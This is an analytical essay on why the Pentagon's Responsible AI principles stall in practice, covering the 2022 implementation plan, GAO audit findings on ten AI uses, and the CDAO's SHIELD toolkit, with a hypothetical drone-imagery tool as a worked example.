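# Why responsible AI principles stall inside the US Department of Defense, and what that predicts for frontier AI labs

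## What did the Pentagon adopt, and what would it take to put it into practice?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) adopted five principles for its use of artificial intelligence. They apply to software that helps choose which officers to promote as well as software that picks out targets. The department calls the work of putting them into practice Responsible AI. It states on its *Responsible AI* page that it neither develops nor deploys AI capabilities that are inconsistent with the principles. The department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Whether the department keeps its commitment for any one use depends on documents, tests and people that the principles do not supply. The companies that build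 the most capable AI systems have since published their own safety policies, and they too have to turn written commitments into engineers' daily work.

### The five principles and their origin

The Secretary of Defense, then Mark Esper, adopted the AI Ethical Principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and the department announced them three days later. The text is five sentences long, one for each principle:

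- *Responsible*: staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop, deploy and use AI, and they stay answerable for it.
- *Equitable*: the department works deliberately to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- *Traceable*: the people concerned understand the technology, its development and its operation well enough for their jobs, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
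- *Reliable*: every AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses for as long as it is in service.
- *Governable*: engineers build AI to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow the shutdown of a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports that Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, said the principles apply in combat and outside it. The department was preparing to accelerate its use of AI on the battlefield when it adopted them, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

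The Pentagon's AI principles came after a dispute with Silicon Valley over Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in imagery and video using AI. Google worked on the project at first, but in spring 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter of protest, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. The next month the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to develop a set of principles. In Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress also made a senior official responsible for developing ethical and legal policies for military AI, but left their content to the department.

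The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing its principles. It held public sessions at two universities and three expert roundtables, heard from more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and tested the draft in a classified exercise, according to its *AI Principles* of October 2019. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also scrutinized the draft. The longer supporting document to *AI Principles* gives several reasons for the effort, including repairing ties with universities and companies that had weakened over thirty years. The Board could only advise the Secretary of Defense, who would decide whether to adopt the principles.

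Esper's version follows the Board's closely but replaces "should" with the firmer "will". The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the *outcomes* of AI systems as well as for their development and use, but the final text drops the word "outcomes". It also tells the department to "minimize" bias rather than "avoid" it. The Board had singled out escalatory behaviour as a reason to shut a system down, but the adopted text mentions only unintended behaviour in general. Dropping "outcomes" probably matters most, since it is much easier to show that staff took care than to answer for what a system did.

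The final text relies heavily on words like "appropriate" and "relevant". The Board took "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and repeated the defence that American diplomats gave of it in 2016. They argued that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the risk, so a single standard would fit badly. The argument is reasonable, but it means that somebody has to decide what "appropriate" means for each system.

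### Who would have to act

Several bodies within the Pentagon share power over AI. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary lead the department, and under secretaries write policy for fields such as research or acquisition. The military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) recruit, train and equip the forces, and they buy most of the equipment. Combatant commands, each led by a senior general or admiral, use those forces in operations, for instance in the Pacific or the Middle East. Separate agencies handle shared work such as logistics and intelligence. The department calls each of these bodies a component.

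Program offices, mostly inside the military services, do the buying. Each one acquires or builds a single system, and its manager answers for cost, schedule and performance. A principle has to reach the program office to change a piece of software.

The department first gave responsibility for AI in general to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which it set up in June 2018. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave the Center the job of coordinating Responsible AI in May 2021, according to *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022) by CNAS, a Washington defence think tank. The department closed the Center in 2022 and passed its work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title that also refers to the officer's staff. The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025 and has since come under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

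GAO describes the division of labour as central guidance with decentralised execution. The CDAO writes policy and offers tools and training. Under the Pathway, the June 2022 implementation plan, the components carry out their assigned tasks and find the people and money to do so. So the contract for a given system usually sits with a program office that did not write the principles, rather than with the office that knows them best. The command that uses the system may have had little part in the principles or the contract.

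### Which documents bind

With so many parties involved, it matters a great deal whether a given document obliges anyone to act. The department's rules on which documents are binding are in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an instruction that took effect in January 2026. Executive Order 14347 made "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes. The table lists the instruments from hardest to easiest to ignore or undo.

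| Instrument | Who can issue or change it | What follows if an office ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Congress can cut money, summon officials or tighten the text; auditors report the breach |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The office has broken a standing order; superiors and the inspector general can demand an explanation |
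| Instruction | An under secretary or official of similar standing, within that official's own field | Much the same, with the signing official as the one most likely to press the point |
| Memorandum from the top | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, by signature alone | It is an order, but its grip depends on whether the leadership keeps asking |
| Strategy | The leaders who published it | A poor progress report, if anyone compiles one |
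| Toolkit | The office that built it | Nothing, unless a stronger document makes its use compulsory |

The memorandum's place needs some defence. A memorandum from the Secretary carries more personal authority than an instruction from an under secretary, and on the day of signature it binds just as firmly as a directive. What it lacks is staying power. Under the 2026 rules a new directive or instruction takes about 160 working days from the first editorial review to publication, not counting the time to draft it. Other offices comment along the way and lawyers check the text. Even cancelling one takes 51 working days. The Secretary can skip all of that with a memorandum, and so can the next Secretary. (A hybrid, the directive-type memorandum, goes through a shorter version of the formal process and normally lapses after two years.)

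Strategies and toolkits are not among the department's formal issuances. When the department launched the CDAO in February 2022, its *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* authorised the new officer to request waivers from directives and instructions that stood in the way of digital projects, whereas no one needs a waiver from a toolkit. Even a directive seldom brings a penalty in the ordinary sense, though. It has force mostly because a program needs signatures from people who can withhold them.

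The AI Ethical Principles were first issued as a memorandum. The first of the Board's twelve recommendations had been to put the principles into formal policy so that they would last. For weapons, this happened in January 2023, when Hicks signed the revised Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The directive reproduces all five principles and makes AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons subject to them and to the Pathway. A stronger document can give force to a weaker one in this way, but only within its own scope, and this directive does not cover AI outside weapon systems.

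Only the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and the senior officials listed in the January 2026 instruction can set policy for the whole department. The CDAO is not on that list, so a new instruction on AI would normally need the signature of the under secretary above the CDAO.

### One principle, followed into the field

Suppose the Army buys software that scans drone video and draws a box around anything resembling an armoured vehicle. An analyst decides which boxes to forward. The software and the figures below are hypothetical. What would it take to make this software governable?

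The principle requires an ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. For this tool, that could mean clearing the boxes from one analyst's screen, turning them off for a whole division, or going back to last month's version of the software, and a different person would have to do each. The Defense Innovation Board left this open on purpose. In a footnote, it considered requiring a complete off-switch for every AI system and decided against it. The department already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI might limit its options.

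Somebody therefore has to turn the principle into a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do, which the Army can use to buy and test it. One requirement might be that the analyst can clear every box within five seconds without losing the video. Another might be that the tool warns the analyst in at least 95 of every 100 cases where the picture falls outside the conditions in which the tool has passed tests. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to jointly formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. That duty is general, so someone in the Army still has to write the specific requirements for this tool.

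Next, the contract has to require the clearing function and the warning, because suppliers build what they are paid to build. It should probably also require the supplier to log each use of the function, keep an earlier version ready to reinstall, and let the Army retest the software after every update. If these terms are missing, the Army can usually add them later, but at a price the supplier sets. A separate GAO report lists defining requirements, setting contract terms, early testing and continuous evaluation among the main difficulties that officials at five federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, reported in buying AI.

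Testers then try the tool on snow, smoke, decoys and vehicles that were not in its training data, and count how often the warning appears when it should. They also watch analysts at the end of a long shift, because a function does little to govern the tool if nobody thinks to use it. These tests depend on the earlier steps, because without a written requirement, a tester can report that the tool made mistakes but has no standard by which to fail it.

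Passing a test shows only that a tool works under the conditions tested. Once the tool is in the field, the Army may fit a new camera or send the unit to a desert, and an enemy may learn what kind of netting causes the tool to make errors. Somebody has to gather error reports, compare them with the test results and know what error rate should raise an alarm. For systems that keep learning in use, the Board's advisers suggested feeding them made-up cases at intervals and recording how the answers change.

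Last, a named person must be able to switch the tool off. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions, which covers the soldier at the screen. But deciding that a tool has become unfit for a whole division, and withdrawing it the same night, requires a particular officer with written authority to do so. The unit must also have practised working without it. An officer who shuts down a tool in the middle of an operation will have to explain the lost capability to a commander, so one who is unsure of having the authority will tend to wait.

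Whether the directive applies to this tool depends on what the Army connects it to. The software could fall outside the directive if it runs on an analyst's workstation, separate from any weapon. If the Army builds the same code into a weapon's targeting system and a soldier still chooses every target, the code becomes part of what the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon system. The rules on design and testing then apply, and the Army must set up monitoring that shows when the tool needs further tests. The tool would still not need senior review, the approval by top officials that certain autonomous weapons require before development and again before fielding. The same software failure could occur in both settings, but different people would have a duty to address it.

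### What counts as a stall

A principle stalls at the first step that nobody is obliged to take. A person or office is obliged to take a step only if a document with some binding force assigns it to them and someone with authority can hold them accountable for not taking it. Suppose the Army's requirement for the imaginary tool includes the warning, but no rule obliges the contracting team to put it in the contract and no superior checks. Then "governable" has stalled at the contract.

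Later steps may still happen after a stall. A conscientious tester might check for the warning anyway, and a supplier might build one because other customers want it. But the result then depends on people doing work that nobody requires of them, and the work may stop when they change jobs. A stall does not show that the tool is dangerous or that people in the program office are indifferent.

A delay looks much like a stall from outside, since in both cases the tool has no working warning. But in a delay, some office has the duty and is late with it, and more money, staff or pressure from above may be enough to get it done. Waiting doesn't fix a stall, because no office is obliged to act. The two can be hard to tell apart when an office holds a duty on paper for years with no deadline and nobody asks about it. That starts as a delay, but once no one is left who would ask, the second part of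 the obligation is gone and it is fair to call it a stall.

A reversal is a decision by someone with authority to withdraw the duty or to give the people who held it a different aim. The work then stops or changes direction because those people are following orders. Outside weapons, the principles rest on the 2020 memorandum, so a Secretary could reverse them by signing another. The new memorandum would not have to mention the principles. If it gave program offices other goals, it could leave the text of the five principles unchanged and still remove anyone's reason to act on them.

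## How was the implementation plan built, and how much of it was carried out?

For fifteen months after Esper adopted the AI Ethical Principles, the department had no overall plan for putting them into practice. Deputy Secretary Hicks ordered one on 26 May 2021 in a three-page memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). The resulting plan, the Pathway of June 2022, split the work into 64 tasks. By April 2026 the department had finished a little over half of them.

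### The memorandum and its six tenets

Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and then set six priority areas, which the department calls tenets:

- *Governance*: set up oversight and accountability in each component and across the department, with clear policies and incentives to follow them.
- *Warfighter trust*: train the people who will use AI, and build a framework for testing it that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
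- *AI product and acquisition lifecycle*: develop the tools, policies and guidance that program offices need to apply Responsible AI at every stage of buying and building a system.
- *Requirements validation*: write Responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements", including those that go before the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers that approves requirements for joint use by the services.
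- *Responsible AI ecosystem*: work with allies, universities, companies and the rest of government, and promote shared international norms.
- *AI workforce*: recruit, train and keep people who know how to do all this.

The principles cover AI and the people who use it, including whether a piece of software is governable. The tenets are mostly about the department itself. "AI workforce", for example, concerns how the Pentagon hires and trains people. Requirements validation is probably the tenet closest to the software. This approach makes sense because every step between a principle and a working system needs rules and trained people. But it also means that the department could carry out much of the plan without changing any particular system.

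The department also expected Responsible AI to speed up the adoption of AI. According to GAO, the Pathway argues that trust does this by overcoming hesitancy about the technology. This gives program managers a reason to cooperate that has nothing to do with ethics, but only where mistrust is holding a project back. If a unit is already eager for a tool, more documentation won't help its program office move faster.

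Hicks assigned the plan to a new Responsible AI Working Council, which the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would coordinate. Its members were to be colonels, Navy captains or civilians of equal rank. They would come from the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and thirteen central offices, including those for budget, law, testing and personnel. The other combatant commands had no guaranteed seat, although the Center could approve more members. People at this rank can draft and debate a text, but they usually cannot commit their service's money.

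The tight timetable gave the components 14 days to name their representatives. The council had 90 days to produce a first version of the Pathway, 120 to report on acquisition and 150 to finish the Pathway. The final version was therefore due on 23 October 2021, but it is dated June 2022, eight months late. During those months the department was also folding the Center into the new office of the CDAO, which probably contributed to the delay.

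### Sixty-four lines of effort

The Pathway breaks each tenet down into goals and then into tasks, which it calls lines of effort. Each comes with the components responsible for it and an estimated timeline, as DefenseScoop reported when the plan came out. The tasks vary a lot in kind:

- *Appoint someone.* Components were to designate or hire Responsible AI leads, who would support the rest of the work.
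- *Build a tool.* The CDAO was to produce a toolkit for project teams. ExecutiveGov's *CDAO introduces toolkit for AI ethical compliance* (2023) describes it as a key deliverable of the Pathway.
- *Count something.* Line of effort 6.1.1 concerns identifying the department's AI workforce, so that it knows which of its people work on AI and which posts need AI skills.

Other work under the tenets is harder to identify as a single product. The trust tenet calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, and the governance tenet calls for clear written policy.

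The plan's tasks differ in what it takes to finish them. The department can complete an appointment by naming someone in a letter, and a toolkit by publishing it. It can complete a workforce count only when every component has reviewed its posts using the same definition. Monitoring has to continue for as long as a system is in service, so the department can only ever finish the framework for it. A tally that marks each line of effort as complete or incomplete therefore gives a letter of appointment the same weight as a change in how the whole department manages its staff.

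The tasks also differ in how much they cost the components, which have to find the people and money for their own share. A service can name a Responsible AI lead at almost no cost by giving the title to an officer who already has another job. To monitor all of its AI systems in the field, the same service needs engineers, data storage and a way to get error reports back from units, and it has to take the money from something else it had planned to buy.

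Later guidance also gave the components considerable freedom over pace. In 2023 the department issued a broader data and AI strategy, which supported Responsible AI through better data management. GAO notes that the strategy directs components to carry it out according to their missions, the law and "self-assessed maturity levels". A component's own assessment of its readiness therefore helped determine how much it had to do.

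The CDAO takes a similar approach in its online guidance on AI readiness, which lists self-assessment questions for organisations, such as whether there is a clear line of accountability for AI-generated outputs and decisions. Each organisation answers the questions itself and decides whether to act on the answers.

Dividing the work this way can succeed if the CDAO learns what the components are doing. GAO describes three offices inside the CDAO with a role in this. The Responsible AI Division was set up to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The Policy Branch works on new or amended AI policy and uses "sandboxes", in which several agencies check particular uses of AI against existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch is meant to gather lessons from across the department about which tools and practices work, but CDAO officials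 told GAO that this was something the branch planned to do. The implementation plan had by then been in force for about four years, which is a long time to run a decentralised programme without a settled way of collecting what the components have learned.

### What was finished by April 2026

The CDAO's own records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on the GAO report. That leaves 35 finished, or about 55 percent. This figure depends on what the CDAO accepts as complete, and a nearly finished task counts the same as one nobody has started.

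The department's own targets are one way to judge whether 55 percent is slow. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the department's management plan for fiscal year 2025 set completion targets of 56 percent by fiscal 2024, 76 percent by fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by fiscal 2026. Fiscal years end on 30 September. Bureaucracy Times is a small news site, and it rightly cautions that GAO's figure is a snapshot from the middle of a year.

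Even so, in April 2026 the department was still one task short of its September 2024 target, which was 56 percent of the 64 tasks, or about 36. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in about five months, after finishing 35 in nearly four years. At its average pace up to then, all 29 remaining tasks would take until the middle of 2029. They could take longer if the department did the easy tasks first, or less time if many of the 29 were nearly done.

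Other records help show which kinds of task were finished, since the count covers only how many. CDAO officials told GAO that naming Responsible AI leads was among the first lines of effort to be completed. The CDAO released its toolkit in November 2023. CDAO's *Statement on DoD 2024* lists other products, including publicly available software for testing AI, frameworks for test and evaluation, and guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI. The Pathway came out five months before ChatGPT, so the generative AI guidelines went beyond the original plan. Apart from naming the leads, a central office can largely do all of this work itself.

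The department had less success counting its AI workforce. In December 2023, eighteen months after the Pathway, GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which positions needed AI skills, so it couldn't work out how many AI workers it would need. GAO's recommendations included a timeline for defining and identifying the workforce. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

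This count is difficult because it isn't always clear who belongs in it. A data scientist who trains models clearly does, but a logistics officer who spends one day a week correcting a forecasting tool may or may not. Someone has to set a rule, and then every component has to apply it to its own posts, which the CDAO can't do for them by publishing a document.

Hicks had also asked in 2021 for the Pathway's actions to come with "corresponding metrics (as applicable)". Bureaucracy Times reports GAO's finding that the CDAO tracked the completion of tasks but had developed no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. The department could, for example, record the share of AI contracts that give it the right to retest software after an update, or the share of fielded systems with a named person who can withdraw them. Without such figures, the department can count 35 finished tasks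 without knowing whether its AI is any more reliable or governable than it was in 2022.

Across all these examples, tasks went better when one office could finish them with a document, a piece of software or an appointment, and worse when many components had to change how they manage people or projects. The examples cover only a handful of the 64 lines of effort, so they can't prove a general pattern. Problems inside the CDAO also made the work harder. The Working Council stopped meeting for months, and by February 2026 the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

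### GAO's survey of ten uses of AI

GAO also surveyed ten of the department's components between 12 June and 14 August 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Bot Mutiny lists them as the five armed services, the commands for special operations and cyber operations, and three agencies, which deal respectively with military intelligence, mapping and satellite imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

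Most of this table comes from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, the fullest press account of the answers.

| Subject | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |
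| Operational risks | Six said they had identified some; four said they had not |
| Requirements | Four said that none for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three did not know |

The phrase "in guidance" means a component could count towards the nine because a written policy provides for an AI review board, and "or begun to" includes components that were still setting one up. Neither is evidence that a board has met, reviewed a project and asked for a change. The same is true of the seven components with oversight activities. These results describe governance on paper, where one would expect the Pathway to have done best.

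Four of ten respondents said their offices had identified no operational risks for the project. It's hard to believe any military AI project has none. A tool that recognises targets can mistake a tractor for a launcher, and an agent can carry out the wrong instruction. More likely, nobody had done the analysis yet, or another office had and the respondent didn't count it.

The result on requirements looks like the most damaging, and it's also the hardest to interpret. Hicks had asked for requirements validation in 2021, as one of the six tenets. Four years later, four projects out of ten had no requirement that the respondent could connect to the tenets. But the tenets are an odd thing to match requirements against. If the Army required its image software to give a warning when the picture falls outside the tested conditions, that would plainly serve the "reliable" principle. A respondent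 looking down a list of tenets that runs from "governance" to "AI workforce" might still answer that nothing matches.

The four answers are therefore ambiguous. Some of these projects may have had no written requirement for safe behaviour, while others may have had good requirements that nobody had labelled in the Pathway's terms. Missing labels would still be a modest failure for the plan, since they suggest that the people running the project had not used the tenets when they decided what to ask for. But we could infer little from them about whether the software was safe.

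Seven respondents expected monitoring to happen after deployment. This is somewhat encouraging, but they could expect it without anyone having prepared for it. The three who didn't know may have worked too far from the engineers to be sure, though the survey was open for nine weeks, which is long enough to ask a colleague. If nobody they could reach knew either, probably no one had yet written monitoring into the project's plans or budget.

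The totals also don't show how the answers overlap. If the same four projects lacked both identified risks and matching requirements, up to six of the ten had both, which would mean a few neglected projects among mostly sound ones. If no project lacked both, at most two of the ten had both, which would mean that nearly every project had a gap.

GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how widely these findings apply. They make up less than 3 percent of the 378 uses the department had counted by February 2026, and CDAO officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher. The sample also includes none of the regional combatant commands, which use AI in operations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have settled its requirements or monitoring. The respondents also had some reason to present their own components' work well, so their admissions of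 missing requirements are somewhat more convincing than their favorable answers.

### Two readings of the record

A defender of the department could make a decent case from these results. The Pathway set 64 new tasks for one of the largest organisations in the world, whose components had to find the resources for their share, and the department completed 35. It makes sense to appoint people and write guidance before expecting program offices to follow it. Every component in GAO's survey had done something about governance, and most of the respondents reported that risks had been identified and that monitoring was expected. The principles were five sentences in a memorandum in 2020, and by 2025 the department had staff with Responsible AI in their job descriptions, software for testing, and at least the beginnings of oversight boards in nine out of ten components.

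A critic would answer that the finished tasks are mostly preparation. Leads, toolkits and frameworks are useful because they eventually prompt someone to write a better requirement, run a harder test or withdraw a faulty tool. If those steps are in the unfinished 45 percent of the plan, the work done so far could have changed very little about the AI that soldiers use.

The evidence leans towards the critic, but less strongly than the headline figures do. The known gaps in the workforce count and in metrics affect the department's ability to find out what its projects are doing and act on it. The survey answers on risks and requirements show gaps in individual projects, three years after the Pathway. But ten projects are too few, and the answer on requirements is too ambiguous, to conclude that most of the Pentagon's AI lacks such safeguards. A list of the 29 unfinished tasks, sorted by tenet,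 would be better evidence than the total. The critic's case would be much weaker if most of them fell under the ecosystem tenet, which covers things like talks with allies, than if most fell under warfighter trust and requirements validation.

The unfinished lines of effort look like delays rather than stalls for now, because the Pathway assigned each of them to an office and people, largely outside the department, are still asking about them. GAO did its audit because of a provision in a 2024 Senate report. The lack of matching requirements in four projects may be more than a delay. The department could finish a line of effort on requirements by issuing guidance on how to write them, which would raise the tally to 36. But that would not by itself oblige the four program offices to read the guidance, apply it to their own software and pay the supplier for the result.

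## What do the toolkits ask of a project team, and are they used?

The department has offered project teams three sets of questions for applying the AI Ethical Principles to their own software. The Defense Innovation Unit released worksheets in 2021, and the CDAO released a general toolkit in 2023 and a version for generative AI in 2024. A team that answers the questions carefully will probably find problems it would otherwise have missed. But the CDAO's toolkits don't by themselves let anyone hold a project back, and there is no public data on how many teams use them.

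### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit buys prototypes from commercial companies for the armed forces to try. It is separate from the Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the principles. In November 2021, the unit released its Responsible AI Guidelines to apply the principles to that work, as Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*.

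The Guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment, with a flow chart and worksheets for each. The company, the military customer and the Unit's program manager all have questions to answer. At every stage they consider whom the system might harm and how, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Unit's staff then review the answers.

A company's contract may require it to complete the worksheets, and the Unit usually confirms compliance by accepting them, so it can refuse a poor one. But the worksheets are meant to expose and record problems, so one can succeed without solving any. The Unit can therefore reject a superficial answer more easily than an unsafe system.

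The best evidence on how any of these tools works in practice comes from 2022, when eleven companies tried the worksheets on live prototype projects. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates that each worksheet takes two to six hours at each stage, depending heavily on the project's risk. Several companies' first answers were too short to judge whether the project complied. One company was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because it feared giving away trade secrets. The Unit promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted metrics rather than source code, which resolved the concern.

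The Unit could resolve such problems because someone read the answers and had time to follow up with the company. Each project had a program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated Responsible AI team, and the Unit considered their expertise integral to the results. Many program offices elsewhere probably lack comparable staff.

The process worked less well once software was in use. Most companies that reached deployment were slow or reluctant to share how they would run and update their models, unless the government specifically required it. Military customers rarely budgeted for monitoring, and many relied on the company to check its own product.

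The Unit also found that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better. It gave no figures, and good engineering could explain both the grasp and the performance, so this doesn't show that the worksheets improved anything.

### The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit

The CDAO released its toolkit on 14 November 2023. It builds on the Unit's worksheets and on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A team works through questions on a website, which links to more than 70 tools, most of them standard and open-source. The questions are labeled by role, so a data engineer can skip those meant for a lawyer.

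The assessment is called SHIELD, after six activities:

- *Set foundations*: identify the laws, policies and ethical rules that apply, and the harms that could follow.
- *Hone operationalizations*: turn these into things the team can measure.
- *Improve and innovate*: reduce the risks and look for better designs.
- *Evaluate progress*: test the system against benchmarks.
- *Log for traceability*: check the documentation and share lessons.
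- *Detect via continuous monitoring*: watch for declining performance.

Some questions are marked as "gates", which the team should settle before it moves to the next stage. Each team decides what counts as passing a gate, including any thresholds. The guide to the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* describes the whole process as voluntary and without legal or policy authority of its own. The CDAO cautions that the questions in its accompanying risk guide are not go/no-go criteria.

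The program manager is the most likely reader of the result. It may also be useful to lawyers and to the officials who grant an authority to operate, which a system needs before it can run on the department's networks. Their power to turn a project down comes from other rules, but the team can choose to send them evidence from the toolkit.

### One project through the assessment

In the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the questions for the ideation stage start with requirements. A team building the imaginary Army tool that draws boxes around armoured vehicles in drone video would list every situation it expects, such as snow, smoke and camouflage netting. It would then translate the Army's need into functions, and the functions into technical specifications. The tool's warning about unfamiliar pictures would come from this step.

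Next, the team estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk and decides whether to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept it. One question covers the risks of using a system for a new purpose or combining it with other components. It is a good question for this tool, which the Army could later connect to a weapon.

The team condenses the main risks into "Statements of Concern", entries of a sentence or two that it tracks for the life of the project. Three hypothetical entries might look like this:

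| Statement of Concern | Likelihood and impact | Mitigation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting hides vehicles and the tool gives no warning | High, high | Add software that detects unfamiliar pictures | Warning appears in 95 of 100 test pictures |
| Tired analysts forward boxes without checking them | Medium, high | Train analysts and limit shifts | Share of planted false boxes that analysts reject |
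| Another office connects the tool to a weapon | Low, very high | Write down the permitted uses and repeat the assessment if they change | List of connected systems, checked at each review |

The CDAO's guide offers practical help with the first entry. It uses object detection to explain the "governable" principle and recommends tools that estimate how competent a system is to judge a given case. The team would then know what type of software to install, which is much more useful than the principle alone.

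The team returns to these entries in later questions. At the assessment stage, it checks that every concern has a benchmark for success and failure. During testing, it considers deliberate attacks, changes in the data and human error. Before deployment, it tries the tool on the hardware soldiers will use, trains the analysts, checks that the training worked, and sets up a way to report concerns.

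The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* produces a set of answers that the team can export as a PDF or a data file. Suppose the warning appeared in only 80 of 100 test pictures. The file would record a missed benchmark and, if the team had made it a gate, an open gate. The program manager could delay the tool until engineers fixed it, or accept the risk and carry on, since acceptance is a permitted response. Someone else in the Army might still block the tool, but only through a requirement, a test report or an authority to operate.

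### The generative AI version

The main assessment starts from a particular use, which suits an image tool better than a general chatbot. The CDAO published a generative AI version of the toolkit in December 2024, and the Department of Defense page on Responsible AI presented it alongside the main toolkit as a resource for the whole product life cycle. Teams are no more obliged to use it than the main toolkit, and it has no published pilot comparable to the Defense Innovation Unit's. Bot Mutiny reports that CDAO officials told GAO that work on a generative AI toolkit was one reason the Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting.

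### What is known about use

There is no public count of how many of the department's AI projects went through a SHIELD assessment, how many teams finished one, or how many changed a system as a result. Part of the reason may be that a completed assessment need not reach the CDAO, which says teams can use the toolkit without an account and save their work to their own computers. A dashboard for leaders to follow progress and risk across programs was still in development when Johnson and Hanna (2024) presented *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*.

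That briefing lists plans to pilot the toolkit on more projects and hold mock reviews, and it mentions a version already developed for NATO. Other evidence of use is limited. In a 2023 workshop exercise by Robinson and Hanna, participants imagined that the CDAO had asked them to consult one section of the assessment. The software company Pryon published a guide to SHIELD, so at least one supplier thought it worth mentioning to customers. Neither example shows whether a military project used the toolkit.

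In its reply to GAO's 2025 survey, the Marine Corps reported a more basic obstacle, which was that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This fits the CDAO's description of the toolkit as accessible at "IL2" and "IL5", which are security levels for unclassified information. Secret material needs a higher level. Johnson and Hanna had listed classified versions among their plans in February 2024, more than a year before the survey.

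The gap matters because a list of a targeting tool's weaknesses is the kind of document the military would classify. The questions are public, so a team could copy them onto a classified computer and answer them there. But the team would lose the site's filters and links, and would have to do extra work to follow an optional process.

Some teams may also be unable to answer the questions because their suppliers won't tell them what data went into the model, and a better website would not fix that. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

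In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports that officials say AI projects don't always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. It would be surprising if projects adhered closely to the toolkits, since a program office breaks no rule just by never opening one.

### Are the toolkits still maintained?

The CDAO was still improving the toolkit in September 2025. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) describes a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that shows only the most essential questions, and a portal where teams can share tools and documents. Johnson and Hanna had earlier pointed out that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, so the short version was a sensible response.

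There are weaker signs in 2026 that the toolkits are being maintained. The CDAO's *Resources* page still listed both in June, but the newest entry on the page was from January 2025. By August the CDAO had renamed the main toolkit the AI Assurance Toolkit. The toolkit's summary still referred to the AI Ethical Principles but no longer included a phrase about "ethical considerations" that the CDAO had used in February. The official page for the CDAO's *AI Assurance* work read only "Coming Soon" in May and August.

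On 18 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI. It moved the office's public resources to a new website and said existing programs would continue, according to Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category* (2026). The department was still offering the main toolkit in August and had announced no withdrawal by the end of November. But a new name and a trimmed summary don't show that anyone is updating the questions, and the Responsible AI Division had few people to do it.

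### Do tools work when no decision depends on them?

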